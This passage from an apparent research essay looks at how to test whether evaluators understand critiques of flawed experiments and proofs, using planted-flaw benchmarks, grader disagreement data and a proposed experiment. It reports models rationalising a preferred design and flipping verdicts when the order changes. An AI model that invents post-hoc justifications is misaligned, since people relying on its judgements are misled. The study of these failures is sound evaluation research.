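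The explanations may also be weaker evidence than they seem. The two designs are nearly identical, so a model can find the edited detail by comparing them. A model that already favours one design can then look for a reason to reject the other. In one example, a model criticised a design for excluding certain failures from its success rate, then praised the same exclusion when the order of the designs changed. Models also excused flaws as standard practice, or preferred a flawed design because it gave more detail.

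Some of these failures were avoidable. On a set of harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when they were also told its type. Getting these hints is a little like reading a critique, and the improvement suggests that the models could often recognise the problem but gave it too little weight.

Evaluators rarely have a sound version of the work to compare with the flawed one. Every model was less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points, when it scored each design separately than when it compared the two. Opus 5 still did best, but it scored the original higher only 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two methods also agreed only weakly on which pairs a model got right. Results from a test that shows evaluators both versions may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would judge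 a single version.

### Flaws with no failing case to run

About a fifth of the planted flaws were confounded comparisons, in which something else changes along with the thing under study. Suppose pupils taught fractions by a new method average 75 on a test and pupils taught by the old method average 70, but all the new-method classes had experienced teachers. A critic objects that the teachers' experience may explain the difference. The critic cannot point to an input for which the study gives a wrong output, and the new method may still be better.

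A counterexample task can still require a situation that fits the results but makes the conclusion false. For example, the method might add nothing, while experienced teachers add five points whichever method they use. An evaluator who remembers only that "something else could explain it" might suggest that the pupils were tired. Tiredness doesn't explain why one group did better, unless the other group was more tired.

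A computer can check the evaluator's answer by simulating classes in which the method has no effect and experience adds five points. The study's analysis would then wrongly attribute the five points to the method. This shows that the design can mislead, but not that experience really adds five points, which the evaluator may have no way of knowing.

In a prediction task, the tester could ask which change would fix the study: more classes, a more precise test, or having every teacher teach one class by each method. Only the last would work, because each teacher's experience would then affect both methods equally. More classes would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of method and experience. To test transfer, the tester could describe one experiment in which an AI model trained by a new method also gets more data than the model it is compared with, and another in which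 both models get the extra data. Someone who has learned to object whenever a study mentions extra data will wrongly reject the second experiment.

A proof can also be faulty when its theorem is true. Suppose someone tries to prove that if *n*² is even, then *n* is even. They start by assuming that *n* is even, write *n* = 2*k*, and conclude that *n*² = 4*k*² is even. This proves only the converse, that even numbers have even squares. No number is a counterexample to the original claim, because the claim is true.

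Here the evaluator can replace 2 with 4 to get a false claim that the same reasoning would "prove". If *n* = 4*k*, then *n*² = 16*k*², which is divisible by 4. The bad reasoning would imply that *n* is divisible by 4 whenever *n*² is, but *n* = 2 is a counterexample.

A prediction question might be whether replacing 2 with 3 improves the argument. It doesn't, although the resulting claim is true. An evaluator who judges proofs by their conclusions will accept the version with 3 and reject the one with 4, though both have the same fault. In a transfer task, the evaluator might have to find that fault in the argument that because people with a disease test positive, anyone who tests positive has the disease.

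Some gaps in proofs have no counterexample. For instance, the word "clearly" may introduce a step that does follow from the earlier statements but takes ten pages to prove. Because the step follows, no case can satisfy the earlier statements and violate it. The tester has to ask the evaluator to explain what is missing or to supply it.

### Who can grade the answers

Someone can check a failing input by running the program, without understanding it. Grading takes more knowledge for experiments and most proofs. Ebadian and colleagues reduced the difficulty by planting the flaws themselves, which gave them an answer key. Their reviewers, who had graduate-level training in machine learning, accepted only 166 of 210 pairs as valid. For most of the other 44, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the experiment but not that it had clearly made it worse.

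The sample contained many of the hardest pairs, and the researchers estimate that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid. Some of the models' supposed mistakes may therefore be reasonable judgements. Only one person reviewed each pair, so another reviewer might have judged some pairs differently.

Graders can also disagree about explanations even when they have an answer key. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 160 of the explanations that Opus 4.7 had marked. Of the 80 that Opus had given full credit, GPT-5.2 agreed on 73 and Gemini on 79. Of the 80 that Opus had given less than full credit, GPT-5.2 agreed on 76, but Gemini agreed on only 57. An evaluator with a borderline answer might pass or fail depending on the grader.

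If the grader doesn't know enough to judge the flaw, using the critique as the answer key would reward agreement with the critic and fail an evaluator who correctly saw that the critique was wrong. Specific claims can be persuasive even when they are false. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to explain their own behaviour made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers. These claims were often wrong and misled other models that used them to make predictions.

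A better option is to have evaluators predict something the grader can observe later. In the teaching example, they could predict whether the five-point advantage will survive when every teacher uses both methods. Someone could then run that study, and the grader would only have to read the result. Running studies is expensive, and a single result can match a prediction by luck, so this option makes most sense for a small set of test cases that many evaluators will use. For some proofs, software can check whether a disputed step follows, but someone has to translate the step into formal language without accidentally repairing it.

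### An experiment that would compare the tasks

A direct experiment would need false critiques as well as true ones. Half of the work that participants read would be flawed, with a correct critique, and half would be sound, with a plausible but wrong critique. Every task would have to allow for both cases.

| Task | Right answer to a true critique | Right answer to a false critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
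| Restatement | An accurate paraphrase | An accurate paraphrase |
| Prediction | The cases that fail | None of the cases fails |
| Counterexample | A valid failing case | No such case exists |
| Transfer | Other work with the same flaw | Other work that really has the alleged flaw |

The researchers would first measure everyone's existing skill by having them judge a few pieces of work without critiques. They would then randomly assign each person to one of the four tasks or to a fifth group that only reads the critiques. People would give a verdict on each piece before and after their task, because trying to build a failing case also checks whether the critic is right.

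A week later, participants would judge 12 new pieces, six flawed and six sound, each with a new critique that would be true only if the piece was flawed. Believing every critique would produce the same overall score as dismissing every critique, so the researchers should report accuracy on flawed and sound pieces separately. Some of the flaws should be of a kind participants had seen the week before, and others should be new. If passing a task predicted better verdicts only on the familiar kind, the task would be measuring understanding of that flaw more than general ability.

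This design would answer two questions. Comparing people who passed a task with people who failed it, after allowing for their initial skill, would show whether passing predicts good judgement. Comparing each group with the group that did no task would show whether doing the task improves judgement. The two answers could differ. For example, trying to construct failing cases might teach everyone to check more carefully, including people who never found one.

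The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that half of each group pass their task and that individual scores on the 12 new pieces have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference between those who pass and those who fail one task would take about 90 people. Showing that this difference is 10 points larger for one task than for another would take about 180 people per task, or 900 in all, including the fifth group. These figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If too few people failed the restatement task for a useful comparison, the researchers would need to grade paraphrases on a scale.

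The experiment would be much cheaper with AI evaluators. The researchers could start a fresh copy of the model for every task, so that one task couldn't influence the next. They would have to keep the first critique and the model's answer in its context when measuring later verdicts, or the model would have no memory of either. They should also repeat each question with the material in a different order, since Opus 4.6 often changed its verdict when only the order changed.
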